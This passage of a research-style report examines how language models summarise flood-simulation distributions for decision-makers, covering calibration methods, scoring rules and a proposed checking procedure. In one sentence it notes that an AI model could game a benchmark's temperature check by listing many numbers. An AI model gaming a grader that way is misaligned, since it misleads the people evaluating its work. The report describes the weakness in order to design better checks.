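2. A stronger model merges them into one paragraph, with a confidence for each claim that depends on how many of the paragraphs made it.
3. The small model trains on these merged paragraphs.

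In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph, and another model, standing in for the human reader, uses it to forecast the answer to a related question. The writer's reward is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the probability the reader model gave to the correct answer.

In both human and automated evaluations, the trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement in calibration carried over to other sets of questions and to writing biographies.

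A simulation would suit this method well, because a developer could draw a run at random and use its loss as the correct answer, without waiting for a real flood. But the reward depends on how the stand-in reader interprets the brief. If that reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 3% and the mayor takes it to mean 20%, training will produce briefs suited to the stand-in rather than the mayor.

Calibration is also a weaker requirement than it sounds. Band and colleagues evaluate the reader's most probable answer, which should be right 70% of the time when the reader gives it 70%. A reader who put 62% on a $2 million loss and 38% on a $10 million loss would pass this check if the $2 million answer were right 62% of the time, even though the reader gave larger losses no probability. Band and colleagues prove that a calibrated reader who acts on the forecast will do no worse than many other decision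 rules, but only for a certain family of loss functions, so a town can't count on that guarantee when it makes decisions about disasters.

Two later methods rewrite a finished answer instead of training the model that writes it. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes uncertain claims less specific so that they are more likely to be true. Applied to the flood runs, it might turn "Losses will be $2 million" into "Losses will be below $50 million", which is true in 97% of runs. This removes the false certainty, but the mayor still learns nothing about the other 3% of runs.

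Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, start from the fact that readers disagree about what a hedge means. They describe a sentence's perceived confidence by a Beta distribution across readers, so that the mean is what the average reader takes from the sentence and the concentration is how far readers agree. Their measure of a bad sentence is the surprise it causes when readers learn the truth:

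surprise = concentration × distance between readers' beliefs before and after

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In one comparison, false statements scored 2.9 when readers consistently took them to be about 81% certain, and 0.5 when readers' estimates averaged 66% and varied widely.

The method repairs a sentence by correcting the average confidence using past right and wrong answers, finding hedges whose perceived confidence is close to the corrected value, and having a language model work them in. Yeh and colleagues report that calibration improved by up to 58% on three sets of questions. Language models supplied the readers' ratings the method uses.

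The method doesn't change the amount of disagreement, because Yeh and colleagues see no natural target for it. A risk brief does have a target, since if losses exceeded the reserve in 3% of runs, every reader should come away with a figure of about 3%. Printing the number is an easier way to achieve that than finding a better hedging phrase.

### Filling in missing words

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct measure of whether a text carries a distribution. It tests whether a single passage can convey a language model's own uncertainty, meaning the spread of its answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly. For example, a model asked a question 50 times may name one city 40 times and two others five times each.

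Their standard is *sufficiency*. A summary is ideal if it carries as much information about the model's next answer as the sampled answers do:

I(samples; next answer) = I(summary; next answer)

I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who read only an ideal summary would predict the next answer exactly as well as someone who read all the samples. Leaving out a possibility or getting the relative frequencies wrong breaks the equality.

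Nobody can calculate these quantities for free text, so SelfReflect uses a fill-in-the-blank test:

1. The model answers the question 50 times, and separately someone or something writes a summary.
2. The model gives 50 further answers, and the test hides one word of an answer at a time.
3. A second model, the judge, assigns probabilities to the missing word after reading the summary.
4. The same judge does this again after reading the first 50 answers instead.
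5. The score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over all the hidden words and questions. Lower is better.

In one example, the judge predicts the missing name in the answer "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901." Given the summary, it assigns 70% to "Barton" and 28% to "Deakin." Given the sampled answers, it assigns them 78% and 18%. The summary included the right names but slightly understated the likelihood of "Barton," and the score reflects this.

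Kirchhof and colleagues then measured how well models describe the spread of their own answers. The table shows scores, in thousandths, for three of the 16 ordinary models they tested.

| Model | One answer, no summary | Asked to list all possibilities | Asked to reason, then list them | Given 20 of its own answers to summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
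| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking these models about their uncertainty produced worse results than letting them give one answer. Four reasoning models did no better. Training on 10,000 good summaries improved scores on the training questions but not on new ones.

Kirchhof and colleagues found that the alternatives Qwen2.5 72B wrote down were nearly unrelated to its actual answers. After reasoning, it listed several possibilities for about 67% of the questions on which it always gave the same answer, and for about 85% of those on which its answers varied. An office that asks a model to "discuss the uncertainty" in its own forecast may therefore get a plausible list that has little to do with how the model's forecasts vary.

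Sampling first and summarizing afterwards worked for nearly all the models, and on one set of questions their summaries scored about as well as those people wrote from the same samples (88 against 90). This is encouraging for briefs because simulation runs are samples that already exist outside the model. But the samples in these tests were short, factual answers, and there were at most 20 of them, so the result doesn't show that a model can summarize 1,000 numbers with a long tail.

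SelfReflect would also need changes before it could grade a flood brief. A reference set of 50 runs contains no $1 billion loss 78% of the time, so a brief that omitted the loss would usually match the reference. The score also doesn't weight losses by size, so omitting a $1 billion loss need not lower the score more than omitting an equally frequent $10 million loss. Copying all 50 answers into the summary would probably get an excellent score, so Kirchhof and colleagues ask users to report length as well. For numerical runs, it is simpler to ask the reader for probabilities and compare them with the counts from the runs.

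### What a judge model preferred

Many evaluations skip all this and ask a language model to rate the text. Kirchhof and colleagues tested that shortcut on pairs of summaries where they knew which was better. The percentages show how often each method gave the better summary the better score; guessing would achieve 50%.

| Better summary | Worse summary | Judge model | SelfReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
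| Correct | Key facts altered | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| Complete | Correct, but missing some possibilities and details | 47.3% | 93.2% |
| States alternatives and how likely they are | States only the majority answer | 19.4% | 85.3% |
| Gives percentages for the alternatives | Lists them with "or" | 35.1% | 80.1% |

The judge was good at finding false statements but no better than guessing at finding omissions. It chose a summary with only the most common answer over one with alternatives about four times out of five. Kirchhof and colleagues don't explain why. The most common answer on its own may look like the closer match because it agrees word for word with most of the samples.

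This is a serious problem for anyone grading risk briefs automatically. Leaving out the alternatives is modal overstatement, and often tail omission too. A developer who used such a judge to pick the best of ten flood briefs would select for the errors the check was supposed to catch.

The result comes from a small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, and current models may do much better. The judge did well on multiple-choice questions, a setting closer to a numerical brief. Summaries there gave exact percentages for options A to D, and the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true distance between those percentages and the model's answers, compared with 0.65 for SelfReflect. So a judge may be adequate when a brief states its probabilities as numbers, though a program could check those without a judge.

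Human raters are an imperfect reference too. Kirchhof and colleagues showed raters ten sampled answers and two summaries, and asked which summary was better. Overall, the raters agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha 0.72), and SelfReflect's agreement with the majority was nearly as high (0.69, against 0.52 for the judge model). But when raters compared a good summary with a single answer, agreement among them fell to 0.44, and the judge model's agreement with them was about zero.

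### One mayor's beliefs, scored

Suppose a mayor reads a flood brief and concludes that next year's loss has a 70% chance of being $2 million, a 25% chance of being $10 million and a 5% chance of being $40 million. In the simulation, these losses occur in 62%, 25% and 10% of runs, and the remaining 3% of runs produce losses of $200 million or $1 billion. How far is the mayor's belief from the simulated distribution?

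*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Here it is (0.08 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.005) / 2 = 0.08, which means the mayor has put 8% of the probability on the wrong outcomes.

The other common measures are proper scoring rules, which compare a forecast with one actual outcome. For all three, lower is better:

- Brier score = (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability of an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't
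- log score = −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened
- CRPS = ∫ (*G*(*x*) − *H*(*x*))² d*x*, where *G*(*x*) is the forecaster's probability of a loss of *x* or less, and *H*(*x*) is 0 below the actual loss and 1 from there upwards

With a simulation there is no need to wait for an outcome. A program can calculate the average score over all 1,000 runs and subtract the average that the exact distribution would have earned. The remainder, the *expected excess*, measures only the mayor's error. For the CRPS it depends on the gap between the two cumulative shares at each level of loss:

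| Range of losses ($ million) | Share of runs at or below | Mayor's belief | Gap | Width | Gap × width | Gap² × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 62% | 70% | 0.08 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.051 |
| 10 to 40 | 87% | 95% | 0.08 | 30 | 2.40 | 0.192 |
| 40 to 200 | 97% | 100% | 0.03 | 160 | 4.80 | 0.144 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% | 0.005 | 800 | 4.00 | 0.020 |
| Total | | | | | 11.84 | 0.407 |

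The expected excess CRPS is $0.41 million. The exact distribution has an average CRPS of $13.9 million, so leaving out every disaster makes the score only 3% worse.

The Brier score requires a yes-or-no event. For "a loss above $40 million", the mayor's probability is 0% and the simulation's is 3%, so the expected excess Brier score is 0.03², or 0.0009. The expected excess log score is infinite because the mayor gave zero probability to an event that occurs in 3% of runs.

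The mayor's mean loss is $5.90 million, which is $11.84 million below the true mean. This difference is the total of the table's second-last column. The CRPS and the error in the mean use the same gaps, but the CRPS squares them first.

Now suppose the town can hire a temporary barrier for next year. It costs $8 million and prevents any loss of $200 million or more. Those losses contribute $10 million to the mean, so the barrier saves that much on average and is worth hiring. The mayor believes such losses can't happen, expects the barrier to save nothing, and turns it down. The decision costs the town $2 million on average.

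### Why the scores disagree about disasters

A second mayor has the right probabilities for the disasters but overestimates the chance of a mid-sized flood, putting a $40 million loss at 25% instead of 10% and a $2 million loss at only 47%.

| Measure | Mayor who forgets the disasters | Mayor who exaggerates $40 million floods |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Excess CRPS ($ million) | 0.41 | 0.86 |
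| Excess Brier score, loss above $40 million | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Excess log score | infinite | 0.08 |
| Error in the mean ($ million) | −11.84 | +5.70 |
| Believed expected shortfall, worst 5% (true value $216 million) | $40 million | $216 million |
| Barrier | turns it down | hires it |

Total variation and CRPS both give a better score to the mayor who forgets the disasters. Total variation does not account for what the outcomes cost. CRPS accounts for cost through the width of each range, but it squares the gaps in cumulative probability, which shrinks a gap of 0.005 far more than a gap of 0.08. The range between $200 million and $1 billion contributes a third of the error in the mean but only 5% of the excess CRPS.

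The Brier score is so forgiving because of the decisions it averages over. Hiring the barrier is worthwhile if the chance of a disaster is above 2.4%, which is the $8 million cost of hiring it divided by the $333 million that an average disaster costs. Other precautions have other thresholds. The Brier score is equivalent to averaging the cost of mistakes over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, with equal weight on each. Someone who believes the chance is 0% and someone who believes it is 3% choose differently only at thresholds below 3%, so they agree on nearly all the decisions being averaged. But precautions cost much less than the disasters they guard against, so their thresholds fall in that small range.

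An evaluator can change how much weight each risk threshold gets. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds training rewards by averaging over risk thresholds in this way, and the score is strictly proper as long as every threshold gets some weight. A score for flood briefs could put most of its weight on thresholds below 5% and still reward reporting beliefs honestly.

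How well the log score solves the problem depends on the cap that evaluators have to put on it in practice. Without a cap, the penalty for the mayor who forgets the disasters is unlimited. If beliefs of zero count as 0.1%, the limit that Turtel and colleagues used in training, the two mayors tie at about 0.08. If they count as one in a million, the value that Chu and Shen assigned to invalid answers, the mayor who forgets the disasters scores 0.29. The log score also doesn't account for cost, so the ranking would be the same if the worst outcome were a $50 million loss.

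Scoring against real years instead of simulation runs would make this harder to measure. In the 62% of years when the loss is $2 million, the mayor who forgets the disasters gets a CRPS of 0.80, which is better than the 1.83 for someone who believes the exact distribution. So in most years, a brief that omits the tail would score better than a perfect one.

No single number, including the error in the mean or the expected shortfall, ranks readers correctly for every decision. For example, a set of pumps might cost $6 million and prevent only the $40 million losses. The pumps save $4 million on average, so the town shouldn't buy them. The mayor who exaggerates the $40 million floods expects to save $10 million and buys the pumps, while the mayor who forgets those floods correctly declines. *Probability Contracts* (2026), a benchmark with exactly known probabilities, reports the expected loss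 from each action alongside the error in the probability that led to it. A test of briefs should do the same, using decisions like the ones the briefs' readers face.

### Studies that come close

A direct test would start from known outcome distributions, have language models and people write free-form briefs about them, and then record what readers believe and choose. No known study does all of this, but several do part of it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used known distributions, but only with fixed words. Belem and colleagues had people compare the certainty of two texts, but the texts weren't based on distributions. Petridis and colleagues tested converting numbers to words and back, but with a model as the reader.

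The oldest study that comes close to measuring this is *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information* (2016), which extends an online game from Britain's Met Office. Players decided where to send an ice-cream vendor, using forecasts of rain and temperature with known probabilities. They saw the forecasts as graphics, text or both, and the game then drew the weather from those probabilities. Fixed rules produced the text, so no writer had to choose what to leave out. For example, one set of rules described any probability below 1% as "extremely unlikely". The possible loss, a day of ice-cream sales, was also small.

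Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, tested free-form briefs by the decisions their readers made. Over 30 days, three experienced investors and three language models picked shares after reading a market summary that was either written by GPT-4o or transcribed from a financial news channel. The human investors were right in 34% to 40% of their picks after reading the journalists' morning briefs, and in 40% to 49% after reading GPT-4o's. Among end-of-day reports, the language models did best with the journalists' text.

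The human investors made an average of 0.56 or 0.96 sales after reading GPT-4o's morning briefs, depending on how the system had chosen the shares, compared with 1.36 after reading the journalists' briefs. Purchases fell much less. Huang and colleagues suggest that the generated text may lean towards good news. If so, a model's flood brief might lean the same way, but the evidence is thin. Only three investors took part, the drop in sales didn't clearly recur with the end-of-day reports, and nobody knows the true distribution of tomorrow's share prices. Counting correct picks also ignores how much each one gained or lost, so an investor who missed a crash would lose only one point.

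### A direct test

The most important choice in the missing experiment is which distributions to use. If every simulation contained a disaster worth guarding against, a writer who always sounded alarmed would get perfect results. It is better to build pairs that look alike except in the tail:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| 970 runs | $2 million to $40 million, as before | the same |
| 30 worst runs | 25 at $200 million, 5 at $1 billion | 30 at $200 million |
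| Mode | $2 million | $2 million |
| Central 90% interval | $2 million to $40 million | $2 million to $40 million |
| Chance of exceeding the reserve | 3% | 3% |
| p99 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Average saving from the barrier | $10 million | $6 million |
| Right decision at a cost of $8 million | hire it | don't |

If a brief gives only the figures the two towns share, a sensible reader will make the same choice for both, and one of those choices will be wrong. Either mistake costs $2 million on average, so always hiring the barrier and never hiring it do equally badly. Other pairs could vary how often the disaster occurs, or replace the distribution's single peak with two, as with the levee that either holds or fails. Using invented towns, epidemics and power cuts would keep writers and readers from relying on what they know about real ones.

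Several language models would then write briefs of, say, 150 words for an official who has to make a decision. Analysts who write such briefs for a living would get the same material and word limit. Without this control, a bad result could mean that 150 words are too few. Half of the writers in each group should get the raw runs and tools to analyse them, and the other half a finished table of counts. Comparing the halves would separate mistakes in choosing numbers from mistakes in wording. Each kind of writer needs to produce dozens of briefs, because a result from one text may be peculiar to that text.

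Another group of readers, like Chu and Shen's full-information reader, would get the table of counts instead of a brief. If they also turn down the barrier in town A, the problem is how people handle a 0.5% chance of a $1 billion loss, and better prose may not fix it.

After reading, each person would state a median, p90 and p99. These quantiles can't distinguish the two towns, so readers would also have to estimate the chance of a loss above $50 million and above $500 million. Half of the readers should make their decision before answering these questions, because a reader who is asked about losses above $500 million learns that such losses might exist.

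A cautious reader might reasonably hire the barrier in town B if the town can't survive a $200 million loss. The instructions should therefore tell readers to minimize average cost, and any bonus they receive should depend on the average over all 1,000 runs. If the bonus depended on one run drawn at random, hiring the barrier would look like a waste of money 97% of the time.

If each reader made one decision, detecting an increase in correct choices from 60% to 70% would take about 350 readers for each kind of brief, and more if many of them read the same text. That is feasible. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), an experiment on charts, paid 296 people to decide whether to shut down a power grid, with a known best answer for each forecast. The paper chose its sample size by simulating the experiment beforehand, and predicted that effects would be clearest for forecasts near the point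 where the best decision changes. The barrier's cost is $8 million, halfway between savings of $6 million and $10 million, for the same reason.

Language models could replace the human readers in a pilot. They are cheap, and Huang and colleagues argue that their decisions are easier to reproduce than people's. But they may not interpret probability words as a mayor would. Model readers are useful for discarding briefs that nobody could use to tell the two towns apart, but the remaining briefs would still need to be tested with officials.

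## Producing a brief that keeps the risk

The evidence on single steps suggests a procedure for writing a brief:

1. Ask the decision-maker which thresholds matter.
2. Compute every statistic in code, from all the runs.
3. Put the results in a fixed record.
4. Have the model write only from that record, with a number beside each probability word.
5. Check every claim against the record.
6. Ask a fresh reader to reconstruct the distribution from the text alone.
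7. Repeat the checks whenever someone shortens the text.

Researchers have tested records and automatic checks on housing and weather reports. The other steps are based on arithmetic or experiments with shorter texts, and no known study has tested the whole procedure.

### Thresholds before results

Standard thresholds can miss what matters to a particular reader. Schicker, Lexer and Lehner (2026) point out in *Automated impact-based warnings for energy system stress* that weather that strains a power grid often stays below the usual warning levels. One example is a *Dunkelflaute*, a dull, still spell in which neither solar panels nor wind turbines produce much.

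For the flood town, the brief has to give the chance of exceeding the $50 million reserve precisely enough to show whether it is above 2.4%, the level at which the barrier pays for itself. Asking the mayor about thresholds first takes little effort, though nobody seems to have tested whether it leads to better briefs.

### The fixed record

A program should calculate the figures from all 1,000 runs, because a sample often misses the worst ones. Zhang and Li's military system uses software tools to calculate its metrics, but its prompt still includes an instruction to avoid "obvious errors in numerical change judgment". A program could also compare the numbers.

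The results go into a record that has the same fields every time. The flood town's might look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to hire the temporary barrier for $8 million |
| Threshold probabilities | Above $30 million: 13%; above the $50 million reserve: 3%; above $500 million: 0.5% |
| Quantiles | p50 $2 million; p90 $40 million; p99 $200 million |
| Expected shortfall | Worst 5%: $216 million; worst 1%: $600 million |
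| Average loss when the reserve runs out | $333 million |
| Effect of the barrier | Cuts the average loss by $10 million |
| What the 30 worst runs have in common | An unusually wet March in 24 of them, and in 194 of the other 970 runs |
| Sampling error | The 3% could plausibly be 2% to 4%; the 0.5% could be 0.2% to 1.2% |
| Left out | Every run assumes that the upstream dam holds |

The field on the worst runs needs to say both how many of them had a wet March and how many of all the runs with a wet March stayed within the reserve. In an invented example, "24 of the 30 worst runs had a wet March" makes a wet March sound disastrous, but 194 of the 218 runs with a wet March stayed within the reserve. The chance of exceeding the reserve is 11% after a wet March and 0.8% otherwise. If the contractor takes bookings until April and the floods come later, the mayor could wait for the March rainfall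 before deciding.

Weather forecasters seem to value knowing why simulation runs differ. CIRES (2026), a research institute in Colorado, describes a five-day trial in which US forecasters used software that traces differences between runs to particular features of the atmosphere. In a test case based on a February snowstorm, confidence in the forecast was low six days ahead, and the software showed that confidence should improve about three days ahead, when the parent weather system neared the West Coast. Participants thought this would help emergency managers and other users, but the trial collected forecasters' opinions and didn't measure anyone's decisions.

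### What a record does for a language model

The closest test of a fixed record comes from South Korea, where tenants often pay a landlord a large deposit and a public body guarantees its return. *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (Kim, 2026) describes a system that forecasts the share of these guarantees that will fail next month, by region and type of housing. A program puts the forecast, its main drivers, similar past cases and caveats into a record called an *evidence contract*. The language model may put these facts into words but may not add new ones.

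Eight language models wrote reports on 24 synthetic cases under three conditions. They received the raw data alone, the raw data and the record, or both plus a fixed outline. The table shows the percentage of reports that handled each item correctly.

| Item | Raw data | With record | With record and outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk factor | 90.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Most important period | 21.9% | 62.0% | 90.6% |
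| Figures behind the "up" or "down" label | 70.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| Past high-risk episode | 77.1% | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The gains were especially large for small models that an office can run on its own computers. The quality score of one of them, EXAONE, rose from 2.38 to 6.83 out of ten. This would help an office whose simulation data are too sensitive to send to an outside company.

These results are good evidence for selecting the facts before the model starts writing, but weaker evidence that a record preserves the tail, because each case had a single forecast and no distribution. The item most like a tail was the past high-risk episode, and the models still mishandled it in 16 of 192 reports when they had both the record and the outline. The raw data also stayed in the prompt throughout, so the experiment didn't test a model that sees only the record.

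### The AI-Meteorologist and its proofs

*Hierarchical AI-Meteorologist* describes a looser link between text and data. An ordinary program collects an hourly forecast for one place and monthly climate averages, then condenses the hourly data into six-hour and daily figures. A language model then writes a summary, three to five keywords such as "heavy_rain", a "proof" that lists supporting patterns in the tables, and any warnings. A second model adapts the style to the user and is supposed to leave the facts unchanged. The output includes the tables, so a reader can look up the numbers.

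Each keyword should have support in the proof and the tables, but the same model writes the keywords and the proof, and no program checks either against the numbers. The four case studies, all five- to six-day forecasts from October 2025, show why a check is needed. The Manila summary put the daily highs slightly below the October average but called this "a mild warm anomaly". The keywords also included "clear_sky", although all nine hourly rows that the paper prints for Manila show cloud or rain.

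The reports for Cork, Ireland, and Chennai, India, followed the main trends in their tables. For Da Nang, Vietnam, the forecast was 130.8 millimetres of rain in one day, and the system warned of local flooding. The paper says the daily totals kept this extreme from being overlooked among 120 hourly rows. That is plausible, but the paper shows no reports written from the hourly table alone for comparison.

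The Da Nang summary also shows false certainty. It reports "over 130 mm recorded" on 23 October, as if the forecast rain had already fallen. The system had only one forecast to work from, so it would have written the same warning whether one run in 20 or 19 in 20 contained such a storm. A city needs to know how likely the storm is when deciding whether to evacuate people. The paper proposes adding p10, p90 and the share of runs above each threshold, which would allow keywords such as "heavy_rain [40–60%]".

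### Systems that start from many runs

Some newer systems do pass on probabilities. Schicker and colleagues' system for Austria groups 51 runs of a European weather model into five scenarios, each with a probability and a severity grade. It groups the runs by when wind power rises or falls sharply, so that averaging doesn't hide sudden drops. However, its warnings come from fixed thresholds rather than a language model, and the conference abstract includes no figures for how often the scenarios come true.

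Systems built around language models are further behind. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) presents a flood-forecasting agent and acknowledges that the agent only partly quantifies the uncertainty in its forecasts. It compares the reasoning of five language models, but their disagreement is a poor measure of how uncertain the rainfall is. The inputs in *AFDBench* include the spread of an ensemble, but none of its three scores checks whether the text reflects that spread.

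*Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to write US forecast discussions. To separate writing errors from forecasting errors, it gave the agents the weather that followed instead of a forecast. This was sensible for that purpose, but it meant the agents had no forecast probabilities to pass on.

### Tying words to numbers

A model with a good record of the simulated outcomes may still describe them badly. The models that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested did no better at choosing words when the prompt contained the true parameters. The simplest remedy is to have a program look up the phrase for each probability and print the number beside it, as in "very unlikely (3%)". Experiments with readers support this format, and a later check that the phrase and number are still there prevents the model from changing the probability.

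Developers can also train a model to match its wording to its uncertainty. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, did this with three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. In their method, *faithful uncertainty tuning*, the model answers each training question ten times. Its confidence in one answer is the share of the other answers that don't contradict it. A table turns the confidence into a phrase, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70, and a second model works the phrase into the sentence. The first model then trains on these hedged answers. The score for each claim is

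faithfulness = 1 − |certainty the wording expresses − confidence|

Eikema and colleagues averaged the scores within ten bands of confidence and then across the bands, so a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets about 0.5. Training raised the largest model's score from 0.52 to 0.78, while prompting it to express uncertainty yielded only 0.58. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and the improvement carried over to two other sets of questions.

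The table of phrases would be dangerous in a flood brief because it assigns "impossible" to any confidence up to 10%, which includes the town's 3% chance of exceeding its reserve. About a third of the largest model's test answers used "impossible". An alternative list with "highly improbable" at the bottom scored 0.80, so developers can choose safer words without losing faithfulness. But a confidence estimate based on nine other answers can't distinguish a 3% chance from zero.

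The training also matches the words to the model's own answers, but the words in a brief should match the frequencies in the runs. A developer could build the training texts from simulated distributions, but nobody appears to have tried this. Later work also focuses on a model's own uncertainty. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) makes a model's stated uncertainty more faithful. For a brief, a lookup table takes less compute than either kind of training and is easier to check.

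### Checking the draft

Kim's program checks each draft for eight kinds of error, including wrong values, units and dates, and conclusions the record doesn't support. It passes any problems to an analyst, who decides whether to accept the report. These checks have to be specific. In *AFDBench*, a text gets full marks for temperature if any number in it is within 3°F of the input. The paper warns that a model could learn to mention many temperatures so that one is close enough. Similarly, a program that only searched a flood brief for "$1 billion" would accept the sentence "a $1 billion loss cannot happen".

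Open-ended claims are much harder to check. Yu and colleagues asked three meteorologists to label 100 claims as supported by another report, refuted by it or neither. Each pair agreed on only 46% to 57% of the claims, although few of their disagreements were between "supported" and "refuted". The language model that scored the reports during training agreed with the meteorologists about as often as they agreed with each other. Because experts often disagree about what a weather report supports, an office should limit its briefs to claims that a program can match to a field in the record.

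A checker can also miss an error in a sentence that is mostly right. One of the trained agent's reports described much of the southern United States as stable and largely dry, while the official discussion warned of severe weather in the Southeast. The scoring model caught the error there, but when the report's last sentence repeated it after several correct points, the model marked that sentence as supported. A second model checked the final clause separately and rejected it.

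The check should also look for facts in the record that the text omits. Yu and colleagues do this by counting how many claims in the official discussion also appear in the generated one. Their count would treat a missing tornado threat the same as a missing temperature. A flood brief needs a short list of required fields, such as the 3%, the size of the losses and the dam.

Human review can't be the only safeguard. Kim showed a sample report to 51 analysts and other practitioners, and 90% agreed that they could check it against its evidence. But only 63% agreed that it helped them spot errors or overstatements, the lowest rating of any item.

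In the reconstruction test, the fresh reader gets the brief without the record and estimates the chance of a loss above $50 million and above $500 million. The office should decide in advance how much error it will accept. It might reject a brief if the reader estimates the 3% chance at less than 2% or more than 5%. A language model can be the reader in the first round, but Petridis and colleagues found that models assign higher probabilities to most probability words than people do, so a brief that relies on words also needs human readers. The test is plausible but unproven for simulation briefs.

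There is better evidence for repeating the checks after each shortening, because a model's text can sound more and more certain as the model rewrites it. It is probably also safer to write the shorter version from the record than from the longer brief. A one-sentence version could be "Losses exceeded the reserve in 30 of 1,000 simulations, averaging $333 million, and every simulation assumed the dam holds."

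### Two briefs on the same runs

Both of these briefs are 90 words long. The first is fluent and misleading:

> Next year should be normal for the town. Across 1,000 simulations, the most common flood loss was just $2 million, and the central 90% of losses ranged from $2 million to $40 million. Even a bad year would cost about $40 million, which the $50 million reserve would comfortably cover. A more serious flood is possible but very unlikely. The simulations give a clear and consistent picture of the risk. The reserve is therefore adequate, and the town does not need to spend $8 million on a temporary barrier.

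The second keeps the risk:

> In 1,000 simulations of next year, flood losses exceeded the $50 million reserve in 30 (3%). Losses were $200 million in 25 of those and $1 billion in the other five. In the remaining 970, losses ranged from $2 million to $40 million and were most often $2 million. March was unusually wet in 24 of the 30, but most simulations with a wet March stayed within the reserve. The temporary barrier costs $8 million and cuts the average simulated loss by $10 million. The 3% could plausibly be 2% or 4%. Every simulation assumed the upstream dam holds.

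| First brief | Problem | Second brief |
|---|---|---|
| "should be a normal one" | Modal overstatement: 380 runs cost more than $2 million | Gives the range for the 970 smaller losses and the most common value |
| Stops at $40 million | Tail omission: the 30 worst runs contribute over half the mean loss | Gives the number and size of the larger losses |
| "possible but very unlikely" | Readers can't tell how unlikely or how costly | "30 (3%)", with no probability word to misread |
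| "clear and consistent picture" | False certainty: the runs can't show what happens if the dam fails | Gives the sampling error and the dam assumption |
| "does not need" the barrier | Leaves out what the barrier saves | Gives both the cost and the average saving |

A program that only compared figures would pass the first brief, because each figure matches the runs or the town's budget. A check for required fields would reject it. The reconstruction test should too, because a reader cannot work out the chance of a loss above $500 million. The reader can see from the second brief that this chance is five in 1,000.

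The second brief doesn't give the number of $10 million and $40 million losses, so a reader can't calculate the overall mean. It also leaves the recommendation to the mayor, which some mayors won't like. Both omissions seem acceptable here because the brief contains what the barrier decision requires.

### Too much warning, too many caveats

Keeping the tail doesn't help if the brief leads readers to overestimate its probability. "Next year's floods could cost the town $1 billion, twenty times its reserve" accurately describes five runs but omits how rare they are. A mayor who guessed a 5% chance would expect these floods to cost an average of $50 million a year, ten times the simulated figure, and might cut other services to pay for flood defences.

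A test of briefs must therefore count false alarms as well as missed disasters. As *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* explains, a score based only on detected events rewards forecasting too many of them, while one based only on false alarms rewards forecasting too few. Kim faced this trade-off when choosing a forecasting model. The model with the smallest average error caught only 2 of the 25 worst cases. A model trained to avoid misses caught 14, but its average error was 4.1 percentage points instead of 2.7. Models trained with even heavier penalties for misses caught more cases but gave the analysts more to review.

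Caveats can also hide the risk. Consider this version:

> Losses may exceed the reserve in some circumstances. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions and input data, and actual outcomes may differ.

Nothing in it is false, but a mayor who read it could reasonably ignore the simulation. The forecasters in the CIRES trial thought that merely calling a forecast uncertain can frustrate users, but explaining why it is uncertain can build trust. The caveat about the dam, for instance, gives the town something to investigate. An editor can usually delete a caveat that applies equally to every other simulation.

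### What the procedure costs

The second flood brief uses nearly all of its 90 words for figures, which leaves no room to explain how the levee fails. Cutting it further might not make it more memorable. In *Evaluating the Structure of Weather Warnings*, Zwicker, Rode and Feige (2026) tested messages for Germany's weather service and found that people remembered little of them, regardless of length. The figures probably hinder understanding less than many forecasters fear. The Met Office's *why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* summarizes a review of 25 years of research, which concludes that public understanding should not be a barrier to probability forecasts.

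Fixed wording makes briefs easier to check, but it can hide information that the rule for choosing the wording ignores. In one of Kim's cases, the program had to label a forecast "Down" because it was at least three percentage points below the recent average. The forecast failure rate had fallen from 32.92% to 23.71%, so the label was correct, but nearly one guarantee in four was still expected to fail. The model could not change the label, so the report also had to give the rate itself and the other signs of risk. Readers may also skim briefs that look the same every month, although nobody seems to have measured this for simulation briefs.

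Whoever commissions the brief can influence it a lot by choosing the threshold. An official who wants the barrier can ask for the chance of losing more than $30 million, which is 13%. One who opposes it can ask for the chance of losing more than $500 million, which is 0.5% and makes the barrier look like a waste of money. Both figures are correct and would pass every check against the record. The office can make it harder to pick a convenient threshold by fixing several before the simulation runs, printing all of them in an appendix and recording who chose the one in the brief.
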